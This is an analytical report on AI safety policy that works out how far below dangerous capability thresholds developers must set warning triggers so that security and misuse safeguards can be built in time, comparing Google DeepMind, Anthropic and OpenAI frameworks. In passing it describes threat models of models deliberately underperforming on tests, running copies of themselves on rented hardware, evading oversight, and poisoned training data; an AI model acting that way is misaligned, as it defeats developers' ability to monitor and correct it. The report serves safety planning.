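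Some of the work depends on research that may fail. A company at SL5 still has to bring in outside data for training, and an attacker could plant harmful material in it. Nobody knows how to detect such material reliably when the attacker is skilled. For now, the task force proposes holding data in a separate area until software and people have checked it. The task force is also unsure whether any long-distance link between data centres can withstand attack by a determined state. If none can, companies would have to move large amounts of data on encrypted physical media, which might make it impossible to train a single model across several sites. More money would not guarantee a solution to either problem by a given date.

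Managers also put off safeguards that slow their researchers. RAND found that the measures that reduced productivity most were also the most disputed. For example, experts disagreed sharply about limiting how much data can leave systems that hold the weights. Some called the limits very useful and easy to live with, while others thought them ineffective and harmful to ordinary work. Nevo adds that a company that spends heavily on security when its competitors do not falls behind them. Anthropic's trial environments address the delay, since managers who know how much isolation slows work can decide sooner.

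### What developers can prepare in advance

Much of the slow work can start before anyone knows when the dangerous capability will arrive. A developer can draw up an inventory, choose a site, negotiate chip features and begin vetting staff without slowing its research much. It can also build filters for a danger that its models don't yet pose and test them on existing models. Measures that disrupt daily work, such as moving researchers onto an isolated network, can wait until they are needed, provided the network already exists.

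Running these tasks side by side shortens the total. If a building takes two years, chip features three, and staff vetting one, a company that starts all three together is ready after three years, instead of six if it does them one at a time. But some tasks have to be done in order. Nevo's pilot sites, for example, are meant to resolve design problems before construction of the main facility starts.

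A company can lose some of its preparation if its plans change. For example, chips it secured for one generation of data centres may not suit the next. Filters also need updating as attackers learn. Activation times of a few months therefore hold only if the company keeps its preparations current.

The table lists each safeguard's lead time and the strength of the evidence for it. Planners should treat the recorded times as minimums, because most cover only a prototype or start after the work had begun.

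| Safeguard | Time | Kind of evidence | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent weight protection, including much of SL3 | About 1 year | Guess by RAND, 2024 | Most of the urgent measures, if companies give them priority |
| Broad security hardening | 14 to 16 months | Plan by Anthropic | A strong majority of its list, due 1 July 2027 |
| SL4 | No separate figure | None | Requires specialised hardware and possibly changes to data centres |
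| SL5, from early preparation | About 5 years | Guess by RAND, 2024 | Critical measures against the most capable states |
| SL5, through a national programme | 2 to 3 years | Proposal by Nevo | Government coordination of the work, with no guaranteed completion date |
| SL5, starting from SL3 | About 12 months | Guess by Dean | Weights only, with top-priority government help and very capable AI |
| SL5, once prepared | 3 to 6 months | Goal of the SL5 Task Force | Activation only, which nobody has tested |
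| Inventory and trial of isolated networks | 6 months | Record by Anthropic | A prototype without matching physical controls |
| Check that outputs come from the right weights | 6 months | Record by Anthropic | A prototype running on customer systems |
| First strong misuse filter | At least 7 months | Record by Anthropic, with an unknown starting date | Construction under way in October 2024 to activation in May 2025 |
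| Automated testing of filters | 7.5 months | Record by Anthropic | Biological weapons classifiers only |
| Monitoring of internal AI development | Up to 10 months | Plan by Anthropic | Central records and automated analysis, due 1 January 2027 |

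## How far below the danger point must the trigger sit?

A trigger must sit far enough below the capability threshold that the developer can notice it has fired, approve a safeguard and build it before models reach the threshold. If that takes ten months and capability doubles every four months, the trigger should be set at a little under a fifth of the threshold. If safeguards take longer and capability grows faster, it may need to be set at a fortieth or lower.

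### The formula

A developer needs L + E + D of notice, where L is the lead time, E is the evaluation interval, and D is the decision delay, the time managers take to approve the safeguard once they have the result.

The calculation uses the full length of E because the developer can't choose when in the testing cycle a model passes the level. The average wait is half of E, but a developer that planned for the average would be late about half the time.

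To convert this notice from months into a test score, suppose capability doubles every d months. One doubling time before a model reaches the threshold, capability stands at half the threshold, and two doubling times before, it stands at a quarter. The required notice contains (L + E + D)/d doubling times, which gives the formula:

warning level = threshold × 2^(−(L + E + D)/d)

### A worked example

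Suppose a model becomes dangerous at a time horizon of 32 hours. No published safety policy uses this threshold, which is chosen only to make the arithmetic easy. The safeguard takes six months to build, roughly as long as a misuse filter. The developer tests every three months and its managers need one month to decide, so it needs ten months' notice.

If capability doubles every four months, ten months contain two and a half doublings, and the warning level is about 5.7 hours. If models reach 32 hours on 1 January 2029, they pass 5.7 hours on 1 March 2028. In the worst case, the developer has just finished a round of tests and doesn't get the next result until 1 June. Managers approve the safeguard on 1 July, and the builders finish it on 1 January 2029, the day models reach 32 hours.

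The warning level rises to about 12 hours if the doubling time is seven months and falls to about 3 hours if it is 89 days. Researchers have reported all three doubling times for time horizons, over different periods.

Longer building times have a larger effect. If the safeguard takes 18 months and capability doubles every four months, the warning level drops to about 42 minutes. If it takes three years, as a new chip feature might, the level drops below two minutes. Models passed that point years ago, so no trigger on this scale can give enough notice, and a developer that expects to need such a safeguard has to start building it without waiting for a trigger.

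Saving a month on testing or approval reduces the required notice as much as saving a month on building, and is often easier to achieve. If the developer tests monthly and managers approve the safeguard in advance, the required notice in the six-month example falls from ten months to seven, and the warning level rises from 5.7 hours to about 9.5. For the 18-month safeguard, the same changes raise the level from 42 to 71 minutes, which is still very early.

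### Planning with uncertain numbers

Developers know none of these quantities exactly. The table gives the warning level for the 32-hour threshold under a range of assumptions, with the margin below the threshold in brackets.

| Required notice | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 14.5 hours (2.2 times) | 8 hours (4 times) | 5 hours (6.3 times) |
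| 12 months | 9.8 hours (3.3 times) | 4 hours (8 times) | 2 hours (16 times) |
| 16 months | 6.6 hours (4.9 times) | 2 hours (16 times) | 48 minutes (40 times) |

The margin ranges from about 2 times to about 40 times, even though the required notice only doubles across the table and the doubling time varies by only slightly more than a factor of two. The real uncertainty is wider for some safeguards, such as protecting model weights from the most capable states.

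Overestimating how fast capability grows has different consequences from underestimating it. Suppose the developer sets its warning level at 5.7 hours because it expects capability to double every four months. If capability doubles every seven months instead, the safeguard is ready seven and a half months before anyone needs it, and the developer has spent money early. If capability doubles every 89 days, the model is past the danger point without the safeguard for about 2.7 months.

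The developer may also have set the capability threshold too high. If models become dangerous at 16 hours instead of 32, the developer loses one doubling time, four months in this example, even if every other estimate was right.

Firms that hold stock face a simpler version of this problem. In inventory theory, the reorder point is the stock level at which a firm should order more. It equals the expected use during the supplier's lead time plus a reserve called safety stock. If a bakery uses 10 sacks of flour a day, waits seven days for a delivery and wants 20 sacks in reserve, it should reorder when it has 90 sacks left. If it waited until it had 70, a busy day or a late delivery would leave it without flour.

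In a safety policy, the growth the developer expects during the notice period corresponds to the 70 sacks. The developer can add a reserve by planning for slower work or faster progress than it expects. If it expects the work to take 12 months and capability to double every four months, the formula puts the warning level at 4 hours. Planning for 16 months and a three-month doubling time lowers it to 48 minutes, and the extra factor of five serves as safety stock.

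The bakery can learn from hundreds of deliveries how large its reserve should be, and a mistake loses it a day's sales. A developer's models cross a given capability threshold only once, so the developer is more like a firm with a new product, which may hold extra stock until it has enough sales history to judge its forecasts.

### Counting back on the Thames

Flood planners also have to start building long before the danger arrives. After the North Sea floods of 1953, engineers took 30 years to plan and build the Thames Barrier and its associated defences, which protect London from tidal flooding. Another major change to the system would take an estimated 20 to 30 years, according to the German development agency GIZ (2024).

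The Thames Estuary 2100 plan deals with this by setting dates for decisions. Ramsbottom and Reeder (2008) describe the method in *Adapting flood risk management for an uncertain future*. Planners choose something they can measure, such as the sea level at Southend, near the mouth of the estuary. They work out the value at which the existing defences will no longer give the required protection, and estimate how long the next improvement will take to plan and build. Then they extend the measured trend to the date when it reaches that value, and count back by the lead time to get what they call a decision point.

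Climate London's *An adaptation pathway in action* (2021) gives one of the thresholds, which applies to the water level at Southend that has a 0.1 percent chance of occurring in any year. Engineers should finish raising the defences downstream of the barrier before that level exceeds 5.24 metres above the standard reference level.

Ramsbottom and Reeder allow for uncertainty by drawing a band around the predicted trend and having planners decide early enough to allow for faster change. In their illustration, a faster rise in sea level moves the decision to raise the downstream defences from 2030 to 2015, and the decision to improve the barrier from 2070 to 2050.

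Although a decision point is a date rather than a score, the sea level that planners expect on that date is in effect a warning level. The Thames planners check their indicators every five years and update the plan every ten, according to *Taking an adaptive approach*, a guide from the Environment Agency, the public body that manages flood risk in England. An AI developer could similarly recalculate its warning level after each round of tests, using the latest doubling time.

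The first full review of the plan shows how such estimates can change. The Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* moved the deadline for choosing the barrier's replacement or upgrade from 2050 to 2040, to leave enough time for planning and approval before construction. The chosen option has to work by 2070, so the time between the decision and that date grew from 20 years to 30.

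The agency also raised its estimate of the planning time for the downstream defences from 5 years to between 10 and 15. The defences are still due to be finished by 2040, so planning has to begin between 2025 and 2030 even if construction takes no time. Engineers have far more experience with river walls than AI developers have with data centres built to keep out the most capable state attackers, so developers should expect their lead times to grow too.

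*Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) develops a general method of this kind and tests it on the Rhine delta in the Netherlands. It defines a tipping point as the point at which a measure stops meeting its objectives. Planners need only a rough date for it, for example about 50 years away, 40 at the earliest and 60 at the latest. If the next measure takes 25 years to build, planners who use the middle estimate can wait 25 years before deciding, but those who can't accept any gap in protection have to decide within 15.

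The lead time also depends on what engineers have already built. A measure that extends an earlier one can start later than one that first requires engineers to remove old works (Haasnoot, van 't Klooster and van Alphen, 2018, *Designing a monitoring system to detect signals*). The same applies to AI safeguards, where the short activation time planned for SL5 depends on work done beforehand.

Sea level suits this method because it rises fairly steadily and is easy to measure with a tide gauge. Haasnoot et al. warn that abrupt changes are less likely to give a signal beforehand. AI capability can change abruptly, and it is harder to measure than sea level.

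### How late tests catch a crossing

The formula assumes that every round of tests catches every model above the warning level. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) presents a mathematical model of what happens when tests are less reliable.

In the model, all dangers lie on a single scale from 0 to 10, and AI's true level rises by 1 in each time step. Testers have tests for different parts of the scale, and each part has a detection rate. The higher the rate, the more likely the tests there are to reveal an ability that the AI has. Tests for abilities that the AI lacks always come back negative, so there are no false alarms. Testers use the highest level that any test reveals as their estimate, so they can underestimate the danger but never overestimate it.

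Suppose the detection rate is a constant k. When the AI is x units past the threshold, the chance that testers have still missed the crossing is e^(−kx). With a rate of 0.5, that chance is 61 percent at one unit past the threshold and 8 percent at five units. With a rate of 2, it is 14 percent at one unit.

Bova and colleagues set the threshold at 5 and compare two sets of tests, one with four times the detection rate of the other. Their published results match rates of 2 and 0.5. When the tests detect the crossing, the stronger set does so after half a time step on average and the weaker set after one and a half. The weaker set misses the crossing in just under 10 percent of cases.

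The results get much worse when testers lack hard tests. If the detection rate falls to 0.1 for every level above 6, the weaker set misses the crossing 40 percent of the time, while the stronger set still misses it only about 10 percent of the time. If the threshold lies above the level where tests become scarce, both sets miss the crossing more than 80 percent of the time.

Testing only the highest levels doesn't solve the problem. When Bova and colleagues concentrate the good tests above level 6, the average lag grows by about one time step, and testers can't follow the trend as models approach those levels. They recommend dividing a fixed budget between tests near the current estimated level and tests for more severe dangers. A developer with a warning level needs both kinds, to detect when models reach it and then to track how fast they approach the danger point.

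In this model testing never pauses, so the lag comes entirely from weak tests and adds to the evaluation interval. If one time step lasts three months, the stronger tests add a month and a half to the required notice and the weaker ones add four and a half months. In the 32-hour example with a four-month doubling time, this lowers the warning level from 5.7 hours to about 4.4 with the stronger tests and about 2.6 with the weaker. These levels allow only for the average lag, so a developer using them would still be late when the lag is longer than average.

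A lower warning level also gives testers more chances to notice that a model has passed it. If the warning level sits two units below the danger point on Bova and colleagues' scale, testers using the stronger tests have a 98 percent chance of noticing before the model reaches the danger point, and testers using the weaker tests have a 63 percent chance.

Nobody can yet put real numbers into this model. Bova and colleagues looked at published evaluations by METR and by Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, and found it hard to infer detection rates from them. They say their assumptions are unlikely to hold in practice, because abilities may not line up on one scale, real tests produce false alarms, and a model might deliberately do badly on a test. They also describe how staff on a tight deadline could dismiss an early warning as a false alarm and put their effort into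 justifying the dismissal, which would lengthen the decision delay in the formula even with better tests.

### Jumps between models

The formula treats capability as a smooth curve, but developers' models arrive one at a time. Suppose a developer finishes a new model every six months and time horizons double every four months, so each model's time horizon is about 2.8 times the previous one's. One model scores 5 hours, just under the warning level of 5.7. The next scores 14 hours and sets off the trigger, and the one after that scores 40 hours, past the threshold. Approving and building the safeguard takes seven months, but the third model arrives six months after the second, so the safeguard is a month late.

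Testing the 5-hour model again after three months would not have helped, because the model had not changed. When the time between models is longer than the time between tests, the developer should use the time between models as E. In this example, that lowers the warning level to about 3.4 hours, so the 5-hour model sets off the trigger.

That correction may not be enough if the jump is larger. If a new training method took models from 3 hours to 40 in one step, even a warning level of 3.4 hours would give no notice. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, a study of how the US government might run a single national project to build AGI, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) warns that capabilities may improve in sudden steps. She recommends leaving a significant buffer between the abilities that staff must report and those that would force a pause, and setting very conservative reporting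 levels until researchers have better tests.

Like Anthropic in 2023, she recommends testing both at regular intervals and after a set growth in effective compute. The compute rule helps when progress speeds up, because the tests then come closer together in time. Testing a model during training can also divide a jump into smaller steps, if the dangerous ability grows gradually over that period.

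### Saturated tests and false alarms

Tests can also become too easy. If the hardest task in a set takes a skilled person eight hours, a model that completes nearly all of the tasks might have a time horizon of 10 hours or 40. The developer can still tell that the model has passed a warning level of 5.7 hours. But it can't measure how fast later models approach the capability threshold of 32 hours, so if its estimate of the doubling time is wrong, it can't find out until it is too late to speed up work on safeguards. To avoid this, it has to write tests that reach past the threshold before any model passes the warning level.

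A very low warning level has a different weakness, because it fires on plainly harmless models. If the safeguard takes 18 months to put in place, the developer in the example has to act when models complete half of the tasks that take a person 42 minutes. Everyone in the company would know that such a model couldn't cause the harm, so managers would find it hard to justify a large expense.

Haasnoot and colleagues describe a similar conflict in monitoring between early signals and convincing ones. Measurements of an underlying cause, such as global sea level, often reveal a change early. Measurements of its effects, such as flood damage, come later but are more persuasive to the people who have to pay. Haasnoot and colleagues also want signals to be reliable, with few false alarms and few missed changes. A warning level at a fortieth of the threshold may leave enough time but still fail to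 persuade anyone.

Developers can avoid some of this by using two triggers for a slow safeguard, as with preparing and activating SL5. For the Thames, Ramsbottom and Reeder suggest that engineers might sometimes begin pre-design work early, which shortens the lead time that remains. Suppose 12 of the 18 months go to design, contracts and permits, and the last six to construction. The developer can start the design work when models reach 42 minutes, since a false alarm then would waste little money. Construction then needs only as much notice as a six-month safeguard, so managers can wait until models reach 5.7 hours before committing to the expensive part.

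## What warning margins do current safety policies build in?

The safety policies of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI leave little or no time for building safeguards. Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both stated numerical margins, but these cover only the progress a developer expects between two rounds of tests. In the formula, they allow for the evaluation interval, E, but not the lead time, L. If effective compute grew fifteenfold a year, Google DeepMind's 2024 margin would last about eight months, all of which could pass before the next test.

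### Google DeepMind's sixfold buffer

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, first published in May 2024, defines capability thresholds called Critical Capability Levels. To set one, the company identifies a way a model could cause severe harm and determines the minimum abilities the model would need. One of the first covered a model that could acquire resources by itself and use them to run more copies of itself on rented hardware.

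Google DeepMind aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning (further training after a model's main training). A model should pass these tests, called early warning evaluations, while it is still at least a sixfold increase in effective compute, or three months of fine-tuning, away from the critical level. The minimum safety buffer was therefore the same size as the interval between tests.

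Anthropic's 2023 buffer was larger than its test interval, but this one only equalled its interval. A model that scored just below the warning threshold in one round of tests could be almost at the critical level by the next.

If its warning margin left too little time for safeguards, Google DeepMind planned to pause deployment or development, or add checks such as more precise warning tests, so that no model reached a critical level without suitable security. A buffer of one evaluation interval is enough for a developer that is certain to stop, because it only has to learn in time that a model is nearing the critical level. A developer that wants to keep training needs a larger buffer.

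The company could hardly have calculated a larger buffer in 2024. It had described five grades of security, the highest roughly equal to RAND's SL5, but had not decided which critical levels needed which grade. It also called the technical options for the strongest grade of protection against misuse an open research problem, so nobody could estimate how long that protection would take to build.

### How long a sixfold increase lasts

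To compare these margins with the time it takes to build safeguards, a planner has to convert increases in compute into months. If effective compute grows g-fold in a year, a k-fold increase takes 12 × log k ÷ log g months. The table assumes two growth rates. The first is 15-fold a year, which could come from using five times as much computation and getting three times as much out of each unit. The second is twice as high.

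| Increase in effective compute | Where it appeared | Time at 15 times a year | Time at 30 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | Left over from Anthropic's 2023 buffer after one full interval | 1.8 months | 1.4 months |
| 4-fold | Anthropic's test interval | 6.1 months | 4.9 months |
| 6-fold | Anthropic's 2023 buffer, and Google DeepMind's 2024 interval and buffer | 7.9 months | 6.3 months |

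Doubling the growth rate shortens each margin by only about a fifth, so the choice between 15 and 30 matters less than whether the margin includes any building time.

Suppose Google DeepMind had wanted eight months to add a misuse filter, one to decide and seven to build it. At 15-fold growth a year, effective compute increases about sixfold in that time. The buffer would have had to be about 36-fold to cover both that growth and the sixfold interval. For a chip feature that takes three years to build, growth during the work alone would be more than 3,000-fold.

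### Why compute became a poor clock

The conversion worked best when most progress came from larger training runs. In pretraining, the first and traditionally largest stage of training, a model learns to predict large amounts of text. Researchers had found regular curves, known as scaling laws, that relate the computation and data used in pretraining to the quality of the predictions. Google DeepMind used these laws to define effective compute. Anthropic planned to track effective compute during pretraining, on data weighted towards subjects that mattered for its thresholds, such as coding and science.

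Developers have since got much of their progress from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. This can make a model far better at a skill such as programming while total computation hardly changes. If reinforcement learning takes up 1 percent of a model's training computation, using ten times as much for the next version raises the total by only 9 percent. A rule that requires new tests after a fourfold increase in total computation would not apply, even if the new version had become much better at breaking into computers.

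Longer reasoning causes a different problem, because users can raise a model's ability without new training by using more computation per answer. Many models now write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and they tend to do better when they can write more of it. The same model might fall below a warning level when testers allow a minute of reasoning and exceed it when they allow an hour.

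Both companies used a second measure, calendar time, for improvements after pretraining. Anthropic said in 2024 that it counted these improvements in months because it had no measure of their effect. It also described effective compute as a fairly new concept that it might replace. Calendar time is easier to compare with the time needed to build safeguards, which is also in months. But three months of fine-tuning can bring much more progress in one year than in another, so a fixed number of months doesn't guarantee a fixed distance from the danger point.

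### Alert thresholds

Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published on 4 February 2025, no longer gave a test interval. The company said only that it intended to test its most powerful models "regularly", along with any model that seemed exceptionally more capable than its predecessors. It also introduced the term "alert threshold" for a test result indicating to staff that a model may reach a critical level before the next round of tests.

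Under the new term, an alert threshold still has to cover one interval. The main difference is that the company may test more often, or move the alert threshold, if progress becomes too fast for the buffer. This adjusts for d, the doubling time in the formula. The policy still does not account for L, so a safeguard that takes two years would get the same warning as one that takes two months.

Version 2.0 matched critical levels with security levels, so a planner could now look up the recommended protection and estimate how long it would take to build. It recommended SL2 for models that could help with mass-casualty weapons or serious cyberattacks, SL3 for models that could greatly speed up AI research, and SL4 for models that could fully automate it. It still had no safeguard for models that could undermine human control even while the developer monitored their reasoning. The company wrote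 that it was still researching what to do about them.

Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published on 22 September 2025, now ties the full risk assessment to a new model's first external release, with another assessment whenever a later version is materially more capable. Release is a sensible deadline for filters, but protection against theft is needed earlier. The company may run general capability tests on candidate versions when a training run ends, which would reduce this problem if the tests led to a full assessment early enough.

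Google DeepMind also changed how it might detect models that speed up AI research. It reasoned that outsiders were unlikely to try harder than the company itself to use its models this way, so it could base the alert on its own rate of progress. That should be good evidence, but staff can measure an acceleration only after it has begun. The critical level itself also now applies later. In February 2025 it covered a model that "can or has been used" to speed up AI development substantially, but by April 2026 it covered only a model that has already been used to do so.

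Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) wrote in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, which announced version 3.0, that the company continues to apply safeguards before models reach critical levels, as part of normal development. That practice could make up for a short warning, but they did not say when particular safeguards would be ready.

### What one alert gave Google

Google's cyberattack alert is one of the few for which outsiders can estimate how much notice it gave. According to the model card quoted in ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, Gemini 3.1 Pro had reached the alert threshold but not the critical level, like Gemini 3 Pro before it. Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, so the alert had fired by then.

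Google introduced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September 2026. It wrote in its safety report that it could not rule out that Argon, without safeguards, was approaching the critical level for cyberattacks, according to a passage quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Gemini 4 Argon*. The alert therefore came at least ten months before that finding, and Argon may not yet have reached the critical level.

Ten months is longer than the minimum of seven that Anthropic's first strong filter took, so an alert like this can leave time for a filter if work starts at once. The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon* reports that Google first limited Argon to trusted cybersecurity partners and said it would keep working on "guardrails" before offering the model more widely. Limiting access gave Google more time to work on the filters. If the critical level had called for SL4, the same ten months would probably have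 been far too short.

The alert also gave little sense of how much closer each new model came to the critical level. Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the same status, above the alert and below the critical level, so a reader of the model cards couldn't tell whether the critical level was one model away or five. A second warning level between the alert and the critical level would have helped.

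### Tracked Capability Levels

Google DeepMind did add a lower set of levels in April 2026, but for a different purpose. Version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) introduced Tracked Capability Levels, which cover abilities that could cause significant but not severe harm. The company's *Frontier safety* page still listed 3.1 as the latest version in late July 2026.

The two tracked levels so far cover help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, and stealth and situational awareness, meaning a model's ability to work out the setting it is running in and get around basic oversight. A model that reaches either level goes through a risk assessment, and the company applies safeguards in proportion to the smaller harm.

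*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a 2026 commentary from the research organisation GovAI, explains that an alert threshold is a sign that a model may be nearing a critical level, while a tracked level, although lower than a critical level, is a capability threshold in its own right. A tracked level therefore needs its own warning. Google DeepMind defines alert thresholds only for critical levels, but it uses early warning evaluations to judge how close a model is to a tracked level.

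A tracked level can give some notice of the critical level above it, since safeguards built for the smaller harm may give a head start on those for the larger one. How much notice depends on the gap between the two levels, which is hard to judge. According to the commentary, the tracked and critical levels for weapons differ only in the words "significant" and "severe", which Google DeepMind does not clearly separate in practice. The commentary also calls the definition of the stealth level notably vague. Google has already applied that definition to Argon, and could not rule out that the model was approaching the stealth level.

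Two other provisions in version 3.1 reduce the notice a developer can count on. First, Google DeepMind writes that it may decide on specific safeguards when a model reaches a tracked or critical level, because it can't always foresee what models beyond the current frontier will need. A safeguard chosen then would be late by the full time it takes to build. Second, if a model sets off an alert but the company judges it still far from the critical level, staff may respond by updating the alert threshold. That is reasonable after a false alarm, but without a published minimum buffer, outsiders can't tell whether staff corrected a faulty alert or moved an inconvenient one.

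The company also adapted its testing to newer models. It now aims to test models with suitable amounts of inference compute, the computation a model uses while answering, which addresses the problem of longer reasoning.

### Anthropic's test interval and its checkpoint

Anthropic's original margin, which lasted until October 2024, was a sixfold buffer in effective compute, with tests at every fourfold increase. Version 2.0 of its policy kept the fourfold interval but replaced the three-month limit between tests with a limit of six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, both limits are reached at about the same time. Anthropic kept both in version 2.1, which took effect on 31 March 2025, and version 2.2 followed on 14 May.

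Version 2.0 replaced the sixfold buffer with a judgement. After each full round of tests, Anthropic had to make the case that a model was far enough below every threshold, even allowing for improvements that outsiders could make with widely available techniques. If it couldn't, it would treat the model as having crossed one. Uncertainty could therefore set off the trigger before a model was dangerous. Anthropic expected that there might be a substantial period in which it could neither show that a model was close to a threshold nor rule it out. The length of that period would depend on how good the tests were, so nothing ensured that it would match the time needed to build a safeguard.

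Anthropic also aimed to finish testing and reach a decision within about a month of a model becoming notably more capable, which set a target for part of the decision delay. Testers were to forecast informally how much the results would improve before the next round, so the forecasts covered one testing interval, as Google DeepMind's buffer did.

Another provision let the official responsible for the policy limit further training to less than a fourfold increase if a model was just below a threshold, until the stronger safeguards were in place. Slower growth lengthens the doubling time, which gives developers more months to build safeguards without a larger buffer. But the provision was optional, and it applied only when a model was already close to the threshold.

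Anthropic came closest to a lead-time margin with a checkpoint for AI research. The capability threshold was a model that could fully replace an entry-level remote researcher at the company, or dramatically speed up AI progress. The checkpoint was an easier test of whether a model could complete a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. By the time models passed it, Anthropic aimed to have met, or nearly met, its ASL-3 security standard, which protects model weights against criminals and most insiders. Work on the standard therefore had to start before models reached the checkpoint.

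The arrangement was weaker for the most important safeguards, those needed at the full threshold. Anthropic expected that threshold to require more than ASL-3, particularly if models sped up research dramatically, but in version 2.0 it planned to specify those requirements only once models reached the checkpoint. It did not estimate how long models would take to get from the checkpoint to the threshold. Suppose models passed the checkpoint at a time horizon of four hours and reached the threshold at 64 hours. The gap would be four doublings, or 16 months if the horizon doubled every four months, which is less than half the time a new chip feature might need.

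Anthropic's 2023 commitment to define safeguards one level ahead also became weaker. When it made the commitment, Anthropic admitted that it was "building the airplane while flying it", because it would have to act on some provisions before it could specify others. Under version 2.1, it promised to describe the safeguards for each threshold as soon as feasible, and always before training or deploying a model that reached it. It expected its highest weapons threshold to need ASL-4 protection but left the details to a later update.

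Version 2.1 of the policy allowed Anthropic to publish the requirements as late as the week before training began. Anthropic has since moved to risk reports and a safety roadmap in version 3, and revision 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026.

### OpenAI's deadlines

Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two capability thresholds for each danger it tracks. A model reaches High when it could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and Critical when it could open up unprecedented ones. At High, safeguards must be sufficient before OpenAI deploys the model. At Critical, they must also be sufficient during development, whether or not OpenAI plans a release.

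Both rules set a deadline for finishing a safeguard, but neither specifies how far ahead the work must begin. This is manageable at High, because OpenAI can delay a model's release until a late filter is ready. At Critical, the danger can arise partway through a training run, so the only way to wait is to stop training. If a safeguard takes 18 months to build, work has to start 18 months before the first run that might produce a Critical model. At that point, OpenAI may have tested only models one or two generations behind it.

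High could serve as a warning level for Critical. A developer that began building Critical safeguards when a model reached High would have until its models reached Critical to finish them. That could be a long or short time, because OpenAI based the two levels on the harm models could cause, not on how long the safeguards take to build.

### Precursory capabilities and the 30-day request

Matteo Pistillo of Apollo Research proposed a finer set of warning signs in 2025. He argued that policies should track "precursory capabilities", the smaller abilities a model needs before it has a dangerous one, and that standards bodies should agree on a common list. To run copies of itself on rented hardware, for example, a model would need to be able to obtain money, rent a server, copy its weights there and keep the copy running. A developer could test for each ability separately and see how many the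 model still lacked.

Testing abilities separately has an advantage over a single score, because each missing ability shows developers which safeguard to work on. If models can already rent servers and run software on them but can't obtain their own weights, the developer knows that protecting the weights is the most urgent job. Developers could also tie different safeguards to precursors at different distances from the dangerous capability, starting the slowest work at the earliest precursor.

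A list of precursors gives the expected order of abilities but not the number of months between them, which the formula requires. Models might gain the last three abilities in one training run. To tell whether the first precursor came early enough, a developer would have to measure how quickly earlier models moved from one precursor to the next. The abilities also don't always arrive in the expected order, so a model could lack an early one and still be dangerous if a person filled the gap.

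The US government has asked developers for a much shorter margin, with models submitted 30 days before release. Google said it was taking part in a voluntary government process for pre-release access while it gradually released Argon. Thirty days gives officials enough time to test a finished model and perhaps find holes in its filters, but it is too short to build any of the main safeguards, the quickest of which take about six months even as prototypes. The 30 days are also counted back from the release date, so the request does not address earlier theft.

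### Does any margin come from a building time?

None of these margins is based on an estimate of how long a safeguard takes to build. Google DeepMind sized its buffer by the interval between tests, Anthropic's checkpoint had a safeguard but no stated distance to the threshold, and OpenAI set deadlines. METR compared twelve policies, and the time needed to build safeguards is not among the common elements it found.

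A developer could justify a short margin by promising to stop if safeguards are late, but this works only if the stopping point is clear. In December 2025 the French nonprofit SaferAI assessed twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other industries, and scored them between 8 and 35 percent. Companies generally did not specify the capability level at which they would pause development, which was one of the most widespread gaps. Thezvi, writing about the Argon report, sees companies moving towards running many tests and then judging the results, with nobody willing to commit to anything, although he considers their practical decisions reasonable so far.

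The better objection is that nobody can build a safeguard before knowing what it has to do. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both say that they can't foresee the right measures for models far beyond the current frontier. This is a good reason to delay designing a filter, which depends on how people misuse a particular model. It is a much weaker reason to delay protection against theft, because a developer will want the protections that take longest to build whichever dangerous ability arrives first. The EU's code of practice moves slightly toward early preparation by having signatories estimate when their models will pass the next risk tier.

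Google DeepMind's policy recommends SL3 for models that substantially speed up AI research. Suppose a developer at SL2 needs 12 months to reach SL3, tests every six months and takes one month to decide. It would need 19 months' notice, so if capability doubles every four months, it should set its alert threshold at about a twenty-seventh of the critical level. If the alert only had to cover the six months until the next assessment, the threshold would be a little over a third of the critical level.

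## Were safeguards ready when models neared biological thresholds in 2025?

Anthropic and OpenAI both had filters against biological weapons running when they released the first models they treated as having reached a biological threshold. Google's models set off early warnings in 2025, but Google did not treat any as having reached the threshold. Anthropic's filters were ready because it had started building them months before it publicly warned that it might need them. It is less clear whether its protection against theft was ready, because Anthropic narrowed its security standard eight days before the launch.

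| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| First public warning | February 2025 | February 2025 | Spring 2025 for cyberattacks, August 2025 for weapons |
| Threshold treated as reached | 22 May 2025, Claude Opus 4 | 17 July 2025, ChatGPT agent | Not in 2025 |
| Filters in force for that model | Same day | Same day | Does not apply |
| Public notice | About 3 months | Just under 5 months | Does not apply |

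### Anthropic's warning in February

Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 under ASL-2, its baseline set of safeguards. The next set, ASL-3, applied to models that might have reached CBRN-3, a threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model reaches it when it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such weapons and use them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) measures this help against what the same people could do using the online resources of 2023, with funding and up to a year to spend.

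The test results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet were mixed. In one trial, novices who used a model planned somewhat better than those who didn't, but even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail. On several automated biology tests, the model was starting to match or beat people. Anthropic concluded that the model was still far enough below the threshold, but saw a "substantial probability" that its next model would need ASL-3.

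The warning was a judgement rather than a measurement of the distance to the threshold. Anthropic had admitted in October 2024 that it hadn't designed its tests in one area to establish the sixfold buffer in its first policy, because it couldn't confidently predict a buffer with its techniques.

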